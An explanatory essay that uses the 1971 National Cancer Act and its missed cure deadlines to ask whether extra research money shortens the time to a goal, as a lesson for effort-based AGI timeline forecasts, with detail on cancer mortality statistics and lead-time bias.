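# The war on cancer as a test of whether money shortens the time to a research goal

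## What was the war on cancer, and why do AI forecasters care about it?

The "war on cancer" is the popular name for a campaign that the United States government began with the National Cancer Act, which President Richard Nixon signed on December 23, 1971. Congress sharply raised spending on cancer research and gave the agency in charge new powers, hoping to defeat the disease sooner than ordinary funding would. Some advocates expected a cure by 1976. Cancer remains a leading cause of death in 2026, so the episode is easy to cite as evidence that money doesn't speed up science, though whether it supports that conclusion is harder to settle than it seems.

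Sources disagree about whether the phrase "war on cancer" came from Nixon. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* credits him with it, but the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer* (2023) states that neither the law nor the administration ever used it. Nixon did use similar language when he signed the law, writing of an "all-out assault" and a "great crusade" in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971).

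Cancer is a group of more than 100 diseases in which cells multiply when they should not and spread into tissue where they do not belong. According to the National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?*, it is caused by changes to the genes that control how cells grow and divide. People inherit some of these changes, and others come from errors in cell division or from damage by things like tobacco smoke and ultraviolet light. The changes usually build up over a lifetime. Malignant tumors, unlike benign ones, invade nearby tissue and can form new tumors in distant organs. This spread, called metastasis, causes most cancer deaths.

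The National Cancer Institute (NCI) is the federal agency that funds and directs most public cancer research in the United States. Congress founded it in 1937, and according to the NCI's own history, this was the first time Congress had put money toward a disease that does not pass from person to person. From the beginning, the NCI ran its own research and reviewed grant applications from scientists elsewhere. In 1944 it became a division of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's umbrella organization for medical research. The 1971 Act therefore enlarged a 34-year-old program, so measuring the Act's effects requires separating them from the effects of work already under way.

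### What the Act changed

The push for a war on cancer began in the Senate in 1970, when the Committee on Labor and Public Welfare set up a panel of 13 scientists and 13 laymen to study cancer research. In its report that November, the panel called existing spending grossly inadequate and asked for a national plan, a clear line of authority and the money to carry out the plan. The Lasker Foundation, a medical research charity under Mary Lasker, lobbied the White House in support of the report. In his State of the Union address in January 1971, President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million for cancer research.

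Part of the argument that year was about whether cancer research should stay in the NIH. One Senate bill would have created a separate National Cancer Authority. The Senate committee decided that taking cancer research out of the NIH could endanger the rest of biomedical science, and the law that passed was a compromise that kept the NCI inside the NIH but gave it direct access to the president.

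Under the law, whose full text the National Cancer Institute (NCI) reproduces, the NCI director was to plan and run a National Cancer Program covering the NCI, the cancer work of the other NIH institutes, and related programs outside the federal government. Each year the director would send the program's budget directly to the president. The NIH director and the health secretary could comment on it but not change it, so it became known as the "bypass budget". On other matters the NCI director still answered to the NIH director, though the president now appointed both.

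Congress also created two bodies to watch over the program. The National Cancer Advisory Board had 23 members, 18 of them presidential appointees and the other five government officials who sat by virtue of their posts. The President's Cancer Panel had three members and had to meet at least twelve times a year. It was to monitor the program and report any "delays or blockages" to the president at once. Nixon chose as its first chairman Benno Schmidt, who had led the Senate's panel of consultants.

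The law authorized fifteen new centers for clinical research, training and the demonstration of new methods of diagnosis and treatment. It also provided for an international data bank of research results and for training programs to give the NCI more potential investigators. The NCI's director gained broader authority to award contracts, acquire laboratories and bring in up to fifty outside experts, and could approve grants of up to $35,000 after scientific review without waiting for the advisory board. Congress authorized up to $400 million for the main program in the first fiscal year, rising to $600 million in the third, but it still had to appropriate the money.

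The bypass budget, the quick small grants and the panel that looks for blockages are all meant to reduce administrative delays. They can do little about delays caused by the disease itself or by the way scientists have to study it. The law also sets no deadline for a cure. Its stated purpose is to "advance the national effort against cancer", a much looser aim than the cure Nixon had talked about in January.

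### Crash programs and the forecasting question

The Act launched a crash program, which is a large, fast increase in money and staff meant to reach a stated goal sooner. The obvious models were the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which landed people on the moon. Nixon named both achievements in his State of the Union address and asked for "the same kind of concentrated effort" against cancer. The passage is quoted on another National Cancer Institute page, also titled *National Cancer Act of 1971*.

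The war on cancer rested on the claim that a greater effort would bring progress sooner, which Washington made with varying confidence. In the Act's findings, Congress declared that new scientific leads, if energetically pursued, "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment would arrive. The Senate committee went further. It granted that nobody can force a breakthrough, but held that more resources and better organization "will shorten the time" needed to achieve one. Nixon was more guarded, writing in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (May 1971) that money could "set the stage for faster progress" but would not be enough alone.

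Many AI forecasters face the same question in predicting when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. A calendar-indexed forecast treats each year of sustained work as one chance of success, however many people are working. In an effort-indexed forecast, the chance of success depends on the amount of research effort, measured in researcher-years, money or compute (the amount of computation used to build an AI system). The two methods give much the same answer while effort stays level, but they differ when it surges. If a field packs ten years' worth of its former effort into two years, that counts as two chances of success by the calendar and ten by effort.

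The choice of what to count can change a forecast a lot. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) gave central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 of 4% when counting calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. The compute figure is higher partly because Davidson gave weight to a later starting date for serious attempts at AGI. These numbers are now five years old and look low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of another forecast from the same period, puts the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But people still disagree about what to count, and some recent arguments rely much more heavily on effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a simple model in which AI systems increase research effort roughly a thousandfold, producing more than a century of technological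 progress in a decade. The paper accepts that physical experiments and equipment would slow progress, and still concludes that a century's progress in a decade is more likely than not.

Calls for a crash effort in AI tend to invoke the atomic bomb, as Martin and Halina observe in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020) asked *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* Both of those projects succeeded, and Martin and Halina warn that using such an example implies that the new project will succeed too. A forecaster who looks only at crash programs that reached their goal is likely to overrate what a crash program can do. The war on cancer was modeled on the same projects and used much of the same rhetoric, but its results were far messier. It is therefore a useful, though perhaps uncomfortable, case for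 anyone who wants to forecast in terms of effort.

### When more people save time, and when they do not

Suppose a research goal takes 1,000 researcher-years of work. If the work divides up perfectly, 100 people need ten years and 200 people need five, so a forecaster can correctly predict the date from the amount of effort.

Suppose that only 600 of those researcher-years divide up in this way. 100 people spend the other 400 on four year-long steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. With 100 people, the project still takes ten years, six for the divisible part and four for the sequence. With 200 people, the divisible part takes three years but the sequence still takes four, so the project takes seven years. In general, the project takes D/N + S years, where D is the number of divisible researcher-years, N is the number of staff, and S is the number of years taken up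 by steps that must follow one another. Hiring more people can bring D/N close to zero but doesn't reduce S.

| Staff | Years needed if all the work divides | Years needed with four years of sequential steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 5 | 7 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 |

Each of the four yearly steps is a serial bottleneck, a step that must finish before the next can start, so adding staff cannot make them run at the same time. In medicine, a study of whether patients are alive five years after treatment takes at least five years, however many doctors take part. When the staff doubles in the example, the project succeeds in year seven. Someone who assumes that only the calendar matters would expect success in year ten, and someone who counts only researcher-years would expect it in year five. By year seven the project has used 1,400 researcher-years, so a person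 who had planned for 1,000 might well have concluded before then that the extra effort was achieving nothing.

The classic discussion of this problem is *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's book on software projects. Brooks argued that managers can trade people for months only when workers can split a task without having to talk to each other, as in picking cotton. When each step depends on the one before, extra workers don't shorten the schedule, just as pregnancy takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Brooks also counted the work of training and coordination, which the table above leaves out. New staff need training, and if everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the staff roughly quadruples the coordination. From this Brooks drew his law that adding people to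 a late software project makes it later, though he admitted to "oversimplifying outrageously".

Not everyone accepts the law, even for software. A contributor to Communications of the ACM (2019), a computing magazine, agreed that 36 people can't finish in one month what three developers would do in a year, but thought that Brooks had overstated the cost of newcomers. Cancer research also differs from software development because hundreds of laboratories can pursue separate ideas without constant meetings, so coordination is probably less of a problem than in a single large program. The point about sequence applies more readily to cancer research, and how much it matters depends on how large S is compared with D/N, which nobody knew for cancer in 1971.

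### Three claims that people run together

People who say the war on cancer failed may mean that it missed its goal, because there is no general cure and cancer still kills many people. They may mean that it missed its target date of 1976. Or they may mean that the money saved no time, so cancer medicine would be about where it is today if Congress had never passed the Act. Only this last claim would count directly against forecasts based on effort, and it does not follow from the other two.

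The toy project shows why. Suppose its backers double the staff from 100 to 200 and promise success in three years. They have badly underestimated the remaining work, and the project takes seven years, but it would have taken ten without the new staff. A critic in year five would be right that the promise was two years overdue but wrong to add that the new staff had been useless.

The same caution applies to the Act's admirers. In *Fifty Years of the National Cancer Act*, the National Cancer Institute credited the law with setting off the chain of events that built modern cancer research, and listed advances from immune therapies to programs that cut smoking. Those advances did come after 1971, but some of them might have come anyway, perhaps at about the same time. Working out how many years the money saved, if any, requires comparing what happened with what would have happened on the old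 budget, which no one could observe.

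## What did advocates promise, and by what date?

A lobbying campaign first promised a cure by 1976, and members of Congress then repeated the promise. The officials who ran the cancer program avoided naming a date, and several people close to the program warned of a long wait.

### Mary Lasker's campaign

Mary Lasker was a wealthy philanthropist who had pressed for medical research since the 1940s. According to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* (2021), she traced her anger about cancer to a childhood visit to the family's laundress, who had breast cancer. When her cook developed cancer in 1943, Lasker was shocked by how little treatment had advanced. In 1959 Lasker, whose husband was an advertising executive, told a television interviewer that the country spent less on cancer research than on chewing gum. Senator Ralph Yarborough of Texas was still using the comparison in December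 1970.

For years Lasker worked through powerful friends, among them Senator Lister Hill and President Lyndon Johnson, but by early 1969 both had left office. Funding had also nearly stopped growing. *Federal Support of Cancer Research*, a report prepared for Congress (McKenzie, 1971), puts the rise in the NCI's appropriation for fiscal 1969 at 1%, and a spending limit pushed the following year's figure below that.

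*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the Act based partly on more than sixty interviews, gives the fullest account of what Lasker did next. In 1968 the physician Solomon Garb published a book urging the country to make a cure for cancer a national goal, as it had with space flight. Garb thought the space program had shown that money could buy scientific talent, and that an agency did best with a clear goal and direct access to the president. Lasker gave copies of the book to her friends and invited Garb to New York. In 1969 Lasker, Garb and a few allies formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, which shared an address with the Lasker foundation.

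On December 9, 1969, the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." Its author, Luke Quinn, was a retired Air Force colonel who lobbied in Washington for Lasker and the American Cancer Society. To give the advertisement scientific authority, he quoted Sidney Farber, a Boston physician known for treating children with leukemia. Farber believed that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing.

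Farber had some reason for hope. Before chemotherapy, median survival for children with acute leukemia was four months. By the time Rettig wrote, it was three years in many clinics, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of the disease. But leukemia is a cancer of the blood-forming cells, and most cancers are solid tumors, for which surgery was still the main treatment. Success against leukemia was therefore weak evidence that treatment of other cancers would soon succeed too.

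### Where the 1976 date came from

The bicentennial target goes back at least to Quinn's advertisement, which included the line "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" Quinn chose a national anniversary less than seven years away, a date that suited a slogan but had no connection to how long the research might take.

At Quinn's request, Representative John Rooney of New York introduced a resolution in March 1970 declaring the conquest of cancer "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976". Rooney was a close friend of Quinn's and one of the most feared budget cutters in the House, so his sponsorship was influential. Both chambers unanimously adopted an amended version. Rettig dates the votes to July 15 in the House and August 28 in the Senate, while McKenzie gives September 30 for final passage. The resolution expressed the "sense of the Congress" and provided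 no money.

Later that March, Yarborough proposed the Senate's panel of consultants. He told his colleagues that it should recommend what was needed to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976, the US bicentennial, which he raised again at the panel's first meeting in June. His resolution was more cautious. The Cancer History Project's *Report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer* summarizes it as directing the panel to examine the prospect for success and how to achieve it "at the earliest possible time".

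*National Program for the Conquest of Cancer* (1970), the report of the National Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer, kept that open-ended wording. It set the aim of eliminating cancer "at the earliest possible date", and its main finding was that research had opened up more promising areas than ever before. The panel used 1976 as a budget target, recommending that annual spending rise to between $800 million and $1 billion by then, so the program would reach full size in the year the lobbyists wanted it to finish.

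Other funding figures from the campaign also suggest a longer timetable. Time's *The Politics of Cancer* describes Lasker's favorite proposal as a $6 billion investment over the coming decade. Yarborough remembered cancer researchers testifying years earlier that with a billion dollars a year they would find the cause and cure within ten years. That was also far too optimistic, though several years longer than the public target.

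### What the panel's scientists were willing to say

Lasker strongly influenced the choice of the panel's members. She included veterans of her earlier campaigns, people from advertising and the press, and several Republican businessmen who could head off resistance from the Nixon administration. The scientists were experts from the main cancer research centers, but Lasker and her allies had chosen them with legislation in mind.

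The panel's order of work shows the same priority. It settled its main recommendations by early October 1970, before it finished its scientific survey in November. Mathilde Krim, a scientist on the panel, had written to colleagues in July to ask which research areas held the most promise, explaining that "solid legislative and budgetary proposals" had to be ready for the next Congress. Joseph Burchenal, who supervised the survey, later called it "a good solid report, not a brilliant report".

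Rettig counted 103 areas of promise in the survey: 22 in cancer biology, 23 in immunology, 16 in the study of cancer viruses and 42 in other fields. Researchers could certainly have used more money to pursue so many leads, but the leads didn't show that a cure was six years away, and the survey contains many admissions of missing knowledge and inadequate methods. One panel member expected surgeons to matter most in the near term, drug treatment later, and immunology and genetics only in the long run. Even in its closing appeal for an all-out effort, the panel warned against underestimating the difficulty of eliminating cancer.

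The members also disagreed about whether a crash program was the right model. The staff director came from the Atomic Energy Commission and wanted to manage cancer research the way engineers manage a large technical project. Four of the panel's scientists objected, and the chairman, Benno Schmidt, removed phrases such as "centralized control" from the draft. One member later told Rettig that the staff had been "hot for a Manhattan Project", that the basic scientists had been on the defensive, and that the panel had "fudged the issue".

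### How Nixon came to invoke the atom and the moon

In late December 1970, Lasker and Schmidt asked Elmer Bobst, a panel member and drug-company executive who was one of Nixon's closest friends, to get cancer into the president's State of the Union address. By then Senator Edward Kennedy, a likely opponent in the 1972 election, was about to sponsor a bill based on the panel's report. Robin Wolfe Scheffler, a historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told KFF Health News that Nixon embraced the cause to take the issue away from potential rivals.

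Politics also strongly influenced Nixon's request for an extra $100 million. Inquiries by his science adviser, Edward David, suggested that medical research as a whole could use another $50 million to $100 million. NIH officials had sketched a plan to give $20 million to cancer, $20 million to heart disease and $60 million to everything else. The White House staff recommended putting all the money into cancer.

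In his address on January 22, 1971, Nixon promised a campaign to find a cure but gave no deadline. In a health message on February 18, he backed away from much of his comparison with the atomic bomb and the moon landing. He explained that the space program had faced a technological challenge and had needed no new theoretical breakthroughs. Most medical research did need them, he wrote, and "they often cannot be forced" however much money the government spent.

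By May, when he proposed his own cancer bill, Nixon was crediting the bomb and the moon landing to efficient management, and he asked the country to prepare for a wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration". Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld had used the same phrase before a Senate committee in March. Nixon's comparison was a call for national commitment, and almost from the start his own administration warned against taking it literally.

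### Who objected at the time

David gave the most specific forecast on February 13, 1971, when he told an audience from the country's medical schools that cancer was probably many diseases, which would be overcome in a series of steps rather than by a single cure. He said results might take ten, twenty or even fifty years. He still supported the campaign, and reported that leading biologists would choose cancer over any other medical problem for a concentrated effort.

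In a December 1970 memo, Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, welcomed more money but thought that doubling spending in one year would overload the available laboratories and trained staff. He argued that cancer research most lacked "fundamental knowledge of life processes". In the March hearings, Senator Peter Dominick of Colorado questioned whether a method that had worked for the atomic bomb and the moon landing would work for cancer. But his colleague Jacob Javits, who had spoken of doing for cancer what the Salk vaccine did for polio, told the hearing that a concentrated project could "break through".

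At the same hearing, Kennedy pressed Carl Baker, then director of the NCI, for a comprehensive plan. Baker replied that the institute ran tightly managed programs where it could define clear objectives, and deliberately kept a looser approach where the science was less developed. He offered no date for a cure.

Most of these critics opposed a separate cancer agency or too rapid an expansion, and didn't dispute the bicentennial target. Rettig found that when Congress adopted Rooney's resolution, nobody in either chamber, the NCI, the American Cancer Society or the panel called it "preposterous", and that scientists were silent too. Their silence doesn't prove that they believed in the date, because they stood to gain from a larger budget and would have gained little by challenging a popular resolution with no legal force.

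The cautious officials had interests of their own. In February and March the administration wanted to keep cancer research inside the NIH, and the case for doing so was stronger if progress depended on unpredictable discoveries across biology. Still, David was promoting a $100 million request at the time, and a warning that the money might not produce results for fifty years was unlikely to win support for it.

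### How the program described itself as 1976 approached

In January 1975, about eighteen months before the bicentennial, NCI director Frank Rauscher published a progress report, "Cancer Program is well underway", in the periodical *U.S. Medicine*. The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* reprints it with comments by Otis Brawley, an oncologist and epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University.

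Rauscher wrote of an "ultimate conquest" but gave no date for it, and he did not mention a cure by 1976. He described the program's practical goal as reducing the number of people who developed cancer, suffered from it or died of it. Much of the report covered new cancer centers, screening projects and a research data bank. He closed by calling the outlook for reducing the impact of cancer "brighter than it was".

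Rauscher gave most attention to breast cancer, though he acknowledged that its death rate had not fallen significantly in 35 years. He cited a trial in which doctors gave patients either a drug called L-PAM or a placebo after surgery. Two years later, the cancer had returned in 1 of 30 premenopausal women on the drug and 11 of 37 on the placebo. He also cited a nationwide screening project that found cancer in roughly 300 women who had no symptoms. In about 75% of them, the cancer had not reached the lymph nodes when it was found, compared with the usual 45%.

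Brawley points out that several of these results are only substitutes for the one that matters, fewer deaths. If doctors find a tumor two years earlier than they would have but the patient still dies on the same day, her recorded survival after diagnosis grows by two years although she has not lived any longer. Rauscher did have some better evidence from a study of 31,000 women who were offered screening, in which breast cancer deaths fell by a third over five years.

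The nationwide screening project also did harm. Brawley describes it as an example of putting science into practice too fast, before radiologists and pathologists had enough training to read the results. A later review of 506 very small breast lesions found that 66 were not cancer, and almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy. Rauscher counted the "immediate application" of research among the program's duties, and that kind of pressure made it harder to wait for better evidence, though Brawley doesn't blame the bicentennial target for the harm.

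When the target year came, the President's Cancer Panel (1976), still under Schmidt, conceded in its annual report that it was far from being able to put "either a date or a price tag" on the conquest of cancer. Schmidt remained certain that the problem could be solved, and he assured scientists that nobody in authority thought cancer could be handled like building an atom bomb or landing a spacecraft on the moon. Yet his Senate panel had argued for a separate agency by citing the government's past success with independent science agencies, and Rettig writes that everyone understood this to mean those two projects.

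### The deadlines that followed

Advocates and officials kept setting target dates. In the mid-1980s the NCI set a goal of halving the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000. In 2000 the rate was only slightly lower than in 1980. That June, the President's Cancer Panel told President Clinton in *The National Cancer Program* (2000) that cancer was still killing more than 1,500 Americans a day. The panel blamed the slow progress on a failure to deliver proven prevention and care to the whole population, not on the research effort.

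In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the NCI, announced the far more ambitious goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He expected doctors to turn many cancers into chronic conditions that patients could live with, rather than cure every one. In 2010 the National Breast Cancer Coalition, an advocacy group, set January 1, 2020, as its deadline for ending breast cancer.

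Gary Gilliland, president of the Fred Hutch cancer center in Seattle, was more tentative in 2015. Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) quotes him as saying it was "actually plausible" that curative therapies for most if not all cancers would exist within ten years. In 2016 the Obama administration began the Cancer Moonshot, a federal research initiative led by Vice President Joe Biden, to make ten years' progress in five. Biden relaunched it as president in 2022 with the goal of cutting the age-adjusted death rate (deaths per 100,000 people, corrected for changes in the population's age) by at least half over 25 years.

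| Date of promise | Who made it | Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1970 | Citizens Committee, then Congress | Conquer cancer | 1976 | Missed |
| Mid-1980s | NCI | Halve the 1980 cancer death rate | 2000 | Missed; the rate was only slightly lower |
| 2003 | Andrew von Eschenbach, NCI director | Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | 2015 | Missed; nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer that year |
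| 2010 | National Breast Cancer Coalition | End breast cancer | January 1, 2020 | Missed; more than 40,000 American women died of it in 2020 |
| 2015 | Gary Gilliland, Fred Hutch | Curative therapies for most if not all cancers, described as "plausible" | 2025 | Not achieved |
| 2016 | Obama administration | Ten years' progress in five | 2021 | No agreed measure |
| 2022 | Biden administration | Cut the age-adjusted death rate by at least half | 2047 | Still open |

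The NCI lowered its goal from conquering cancer to halving the death rate, then raised it again when von Eschenbach promised to eliminate cancer deaths, three years after the institute had missed the easier target. Nobody had defined how much progress a normal decade would bring, so the 2016 goal is hard to compare with the earlier ones, and nobody could show that the program had failed.

If a project is on course but late, the time left to finish it should still shrink. Advocates of the war on cancer first set a target about seven years away, and later targets were fifteen, twelve, nine, ten, five and finally twenty-five years away. These figures come from different people with different goals, so they don't measure one expectation changing over time. But two of the goals are nearly the same. In the mid-1980s the NCI allowed about fifteen years to halve the death rate, and in 2022 the White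 House allowed twenty-five to halve it from a lower starting point, so official ambitions for that goal became more modest.

### Why advocates name early dates

People asking for money compete with other uses for it. The day before the panel of consultants presented its report, the Senate voted 52 to 41 to stop funding a supersonic airliner, and Kennedy suggested viewing the cancer proposals in light of that vote. Promising results by a near date helps in this competition, because it makes a vague hope sound like a plan and because a senator can more easily defend a program that might succeed within a term or two than one that might help only later generations.

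The penalty for being wrong comes later and often falls on someone else. Rettig observed that everyone could benefit from the Rooney resolution and no one had to accept responsibility. By July 1976 Yarborough had lost his seat and Nixon had resigned, which left Schmidt to answer the charge that the program had raised false hopes. The defense that the promise depended on money that never came is weak here, because the panel of consultants had asked for at least $800 million a year by 1976 and the NCI received $762 million.

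The advocates may have been sincere. Farber treated dying children and had seen drugs give some of them extra years, so he may well have believed every word that Quinn quoted. But a lobbyist looking for a scientist to quote will choose one of the most hopeful, and readers may then assume that most experts agree. Quinn's advertisement also said top researchers had no doubt that the "final answer to cancer can be found". Many scientists could have agreed with that while expecting the search to take the rest of the century.

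Advocates sometimes warn of failure instead of predicting success. In 1994 a federal advisory panel that wanted more money and better coordination warned that, on its present course, cancer would overtake heart disease as the nation's leading cause of death within five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Panel Urges Full Overhaul of Cancer Research*. Like Quinn's hopeful forecast, the warning served to make delay look harmful. Five years later heart disease was still well ahead.

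The failure of the 1976 target therefore shows mainly that a lobbyist's slogan was wrong, and it is poor evidence about how well experts can predict research. David's range of ten to fifty years is a better guide to what an informed person thought in early 1971, and even the earliest date in that range, 1981, was five years after the target.

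## Did cancer deaths fall, and why?

The US cancer death rate rose for twenty years after the National Cancer Act and has fallen since. By 2024 it was 35% below its 1991 peak and about 30% below its 1971 level. The decline in smoking probably lowered the rate more than any other single change, though screening and better treatment also prevented many deaths.

### How statisticians measure progress

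Older people get cancer far more often, so an aging country will have more cancer deaths even if the risk at each age stays the same. The age-adjusted death rate removes this effect. To calculate it, statisticians multiply the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a fixed standard population and add up the results.

Suppose each year cancer kills 20 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 of every 100,000 people aged 65 and over. If 10% of the population is 65 or over, the overall rate is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 118 deaths per 100,000. If the older group's share grows to 20%, the overall rate rises to 216, though the rate in each age group hasn't changed. An age-adjusted rate that holds the share at 10% is 118 in both cases.

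*Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's annual summary, reports 613,352 cancer deaths in 2023 (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). That was almost 5,000 more than in 2022, yet the age-adjusted death rate fell by 1.5%.

Five-year survival is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Cancer patients also die of heart attacks and accidents, so statisticians usually report relative survival, which compares patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population. If 60% of patients are alive after five years, compared with 80% of similar people, relative survival is 60/80, or 75%.

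The cancer death rate and the survival rate can move in different directions. The death rate covers everyone, so it falls when fewer people get cancer as well as when doctors treat it better. The survival rate covers only people diagnosed with cancer, so prevention doesn't directly raise it. But it can rise just because doctors find tumors sooner or find more harmless ones.

### The record since 1971

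Federal death records show that the age-adjusted cancer death rate rose 8%, from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1971 to about 215 in 1991. According to Siegel and colleagues, it then fell by 1% a year until 2001 and by 1.5% a year after that, reaching 141 in 2023. The rate did not return to its 1971 level until around 2000, almost three decades after Nixon signed the Act.

Siegel and colleagues found that the U.S. cancer death rate fell 34% from its peak in 1991 to 2023. The American Association for Cancer Research, which had one more year of data, put the fall at 35% in its 2026 progress report, as The Cancer Letter's *U.S. cancer death rate declined 35% since 1991* (2026) noted. In *The role of aging in cancer*, Havas, Yin and Adams (2022) measured from 1971, the year of the National Cancer Act, and found a fall of 27% by 2019. They concluded that the overall effect on death rates was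 not an unqualified success. The 1971 baseline is fairer for judging the war on cancer, though the peak is more useful for working out what changed.

Five-year relative survival for all cancers combined rose from 49% for people diagnosed in the mid-1970s to 63% in the mid-1990s and 70% in 2015–2021. Some of the largest recent gains were among patients whose cancer had already spread to distant organs. Their survival doubled from 17% in the mid-1990s to 35%. The older figures come from nine parts of the country and the latest from a much larger area, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

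The most recent national figures come from a joint report that federal agencies, the American Cancer Society and the cancer registries released in September 2026 (summarized in Attobrah 2026, *Annual Report to the Nation*). Cancer death rates fell for both men and women from 2019 to 2023, mainly because the death rate from lung cancer fell. But the rate of new diagnoses rose slightly each year from 2018 to 2022, mostly because of breast cancer in women and prostate cancer in men.

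### Large gains against some cancers and small ones against others

The averages hide very different results for different cancers. The table uses figures from Siegel and colleagues.

| Cancer | Five-year survival, mid-1970s | Five-year survival, 2015–2021 | Change in death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia in children | 50% | 89% | Death rate for all childhood cancers fell by about two-thirds, 1970–2023 |
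| Breast (women) | 75% | 92% | Down 44% from its 1989 peak |
| Lung | 12% | 28% | Down 62% from the 1990 peak in men and 38% from the 2002 peak in women |
| Pancreas | 3% | 13% | Rose slowly from the mid-1990s, then leveled off |

Doctors did largely learn to cure childhood leukemia, the disease that had made Farber so hopeful in 1969. Siegel and colleagues mainly credit better use of established chemotherapy drugs. Survival rose even more among adolescents, from 24% to 78%. The treatment can cause lasting harm, however. In one study of childhood cancer survivors, nearly one in six had a major heart or circulatory problem by age 50, compared with fewer than one in 100 other people.

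The successes against childhood cancer barely affect the national death rate, because cancer kills so few children. In 2023, people under 20 accounted for 1,829 cancer deaths, about 0.3% of the total. Lung cancer will kill an estimated 125,000 Americans in 2026, more than colorectal and pancreatic cancer combined. Judging a national program by the death rate could therefore miss a cure for most childhood leukemia.

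Cancer death rates also differ between groups. Attobrah reports that lung cancer death rates are more than five times higher among people with no education beyond high school than among college graduates. According to Siegel and colleagues, Black women get breast cancer slightly less often than white women but die of it at a 37% higher rate. More aggressive tumors explain part of this gap, but Siegel and colleagues consider poorer access to good care the largest cause of the survival gap between Black and white patients.

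### How survival can rise when nobody lives longer

An earlier diagnosis can lengthen recorded survival without delaying death. Brawley made this point about Rauscher's 1975 report, and it applies to five-year survival too. Suppose a lung tumor will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If he is diagnosed at 67, when he starts coughing, he counts as a patient who died within five years. If a scan finds the tumor at 64, he still dies at 70 but counts as a five-year survivor.

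If 100 men have the same experience, screening raises their five-year survival from 0% to 100%, even though none of them lives longer. Each man also spends three more years knowing that he has cancer. Lead time is the gap between an early diagnosis and the point when symptoms would have revealed the disease, and statisticians call the resulting distortion in survival rates lead-time bias.

Overdiagnosis means finding a tumor that would never have caused harm. Some tumors grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. Suppose 100 people have dangerous cancers and 50 are alive five years later, so five-year survival is 50%. A new test then finds harmless tumors in another 50 people, who are all alive five years later. Survival rises to 67% (100 of 150 patients), though the same 50 people have died. The extra patients may also suffer from treatment they never needed. A twelve-year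 study that Siegel and colleagues cite found that men who had their prostates removed were seven times as likely to have urinary or sexual complications as other men of the same age.

Prostate cancer shows how large these distortions can be. The PSA blood test came into wide use around 1990 and revealed many tumors in men without symptoms. Five-year survival rose from 68% in the mid-1970s to 97% in the mid-1990s, but the yearly trends in Siegel and colleagues imply that the prostate cancer death rate was about 14% higher in 1996 than in 1976. By 2023, the death rate had fallen 53% from its 1993 peak. Siegel and colleagues credit both earlier detection and better treatment, so the test probably did save lives, though far fewer than the survival figures suggested.

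A change in the mix of tumors can have a similar effect. Pancreatic cancer survival rose from 4% to 13% between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021. Over those years, neuroendocrine tumors, a less dangerous type, rose from 4% to 10% of cases, largely because scans for other problems found more of them. Their five-year survival is 72%, compared with 8% for the common type. With those survival rates held fixed, the larger share of neuroendocrine tumors raises the average by about four points, so nearly half the apparent improvement may have come from the change in mix.

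Screening can still save lives if treatment works better on early tumors. Researchers can test this by comparing deaths among people offered screening with deaths among similar people who weren't. The comparison is fair because it follows both groups from the same day. In such comparisons, lung cancer scans cut the odds of dying of lung cancer by 16% to 24% among people at high risk. For the country as a whole, Siegel and colleagues consider the death rate a better guide to progress than survival, because early detection distorts it less.

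### The argument over whether the program was failing

John Bailar, a biostatistician who had worked at the NCI for many years, relied on the death rate for the same reason. In *Progress Against Cancer?*, Bailar and Smith (1986) examined American cancer statistics from 1950 to 1982 and considered the death rate for all cancers combined the best single measure of progress. Survival had improved, but the age-adjusted death rate had risen about 9% between 1962 and 1982, so they judged that the country was losing the war. They acknowledged success against several uncommon cancers and in relieving patients' suffering. They proposed shifting research emphasis from treatment to prevention.

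Eleven years later, Bailar and Gornik (1997) found in *Cancer Undefeated* that the cancer death rate was 6% higher in 1994 than in 1970, although it had fallen 1% since 1991. They attributed most of the recent improvement to less smoking and earlier detection, and called the effect of new treatments on deaths largely disappointing. They repeated Bailar's earlier call for a national commitment to prevention.

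Both papers angered the people who ran the program. Vincent DeVita, the NCI's director in 1986, rejected the first. In 1997 Barnett Kramer and Richard Klausner of the NCI answered the second with an article subtitled "Defeatism versus the Reality of Progress".

Defenders of the program reasonably argued that figures ending in 1982 were too early to show much of what researchers had learned in the 1970s. A new treatment affects national statistics only after it has spread from research hospitals to ordinary ones and enough time has passed to see whether patients survive. The death rate also counts saving a child who lives another seventy years the same as saving an 80-year-old who dies of something else within a year.

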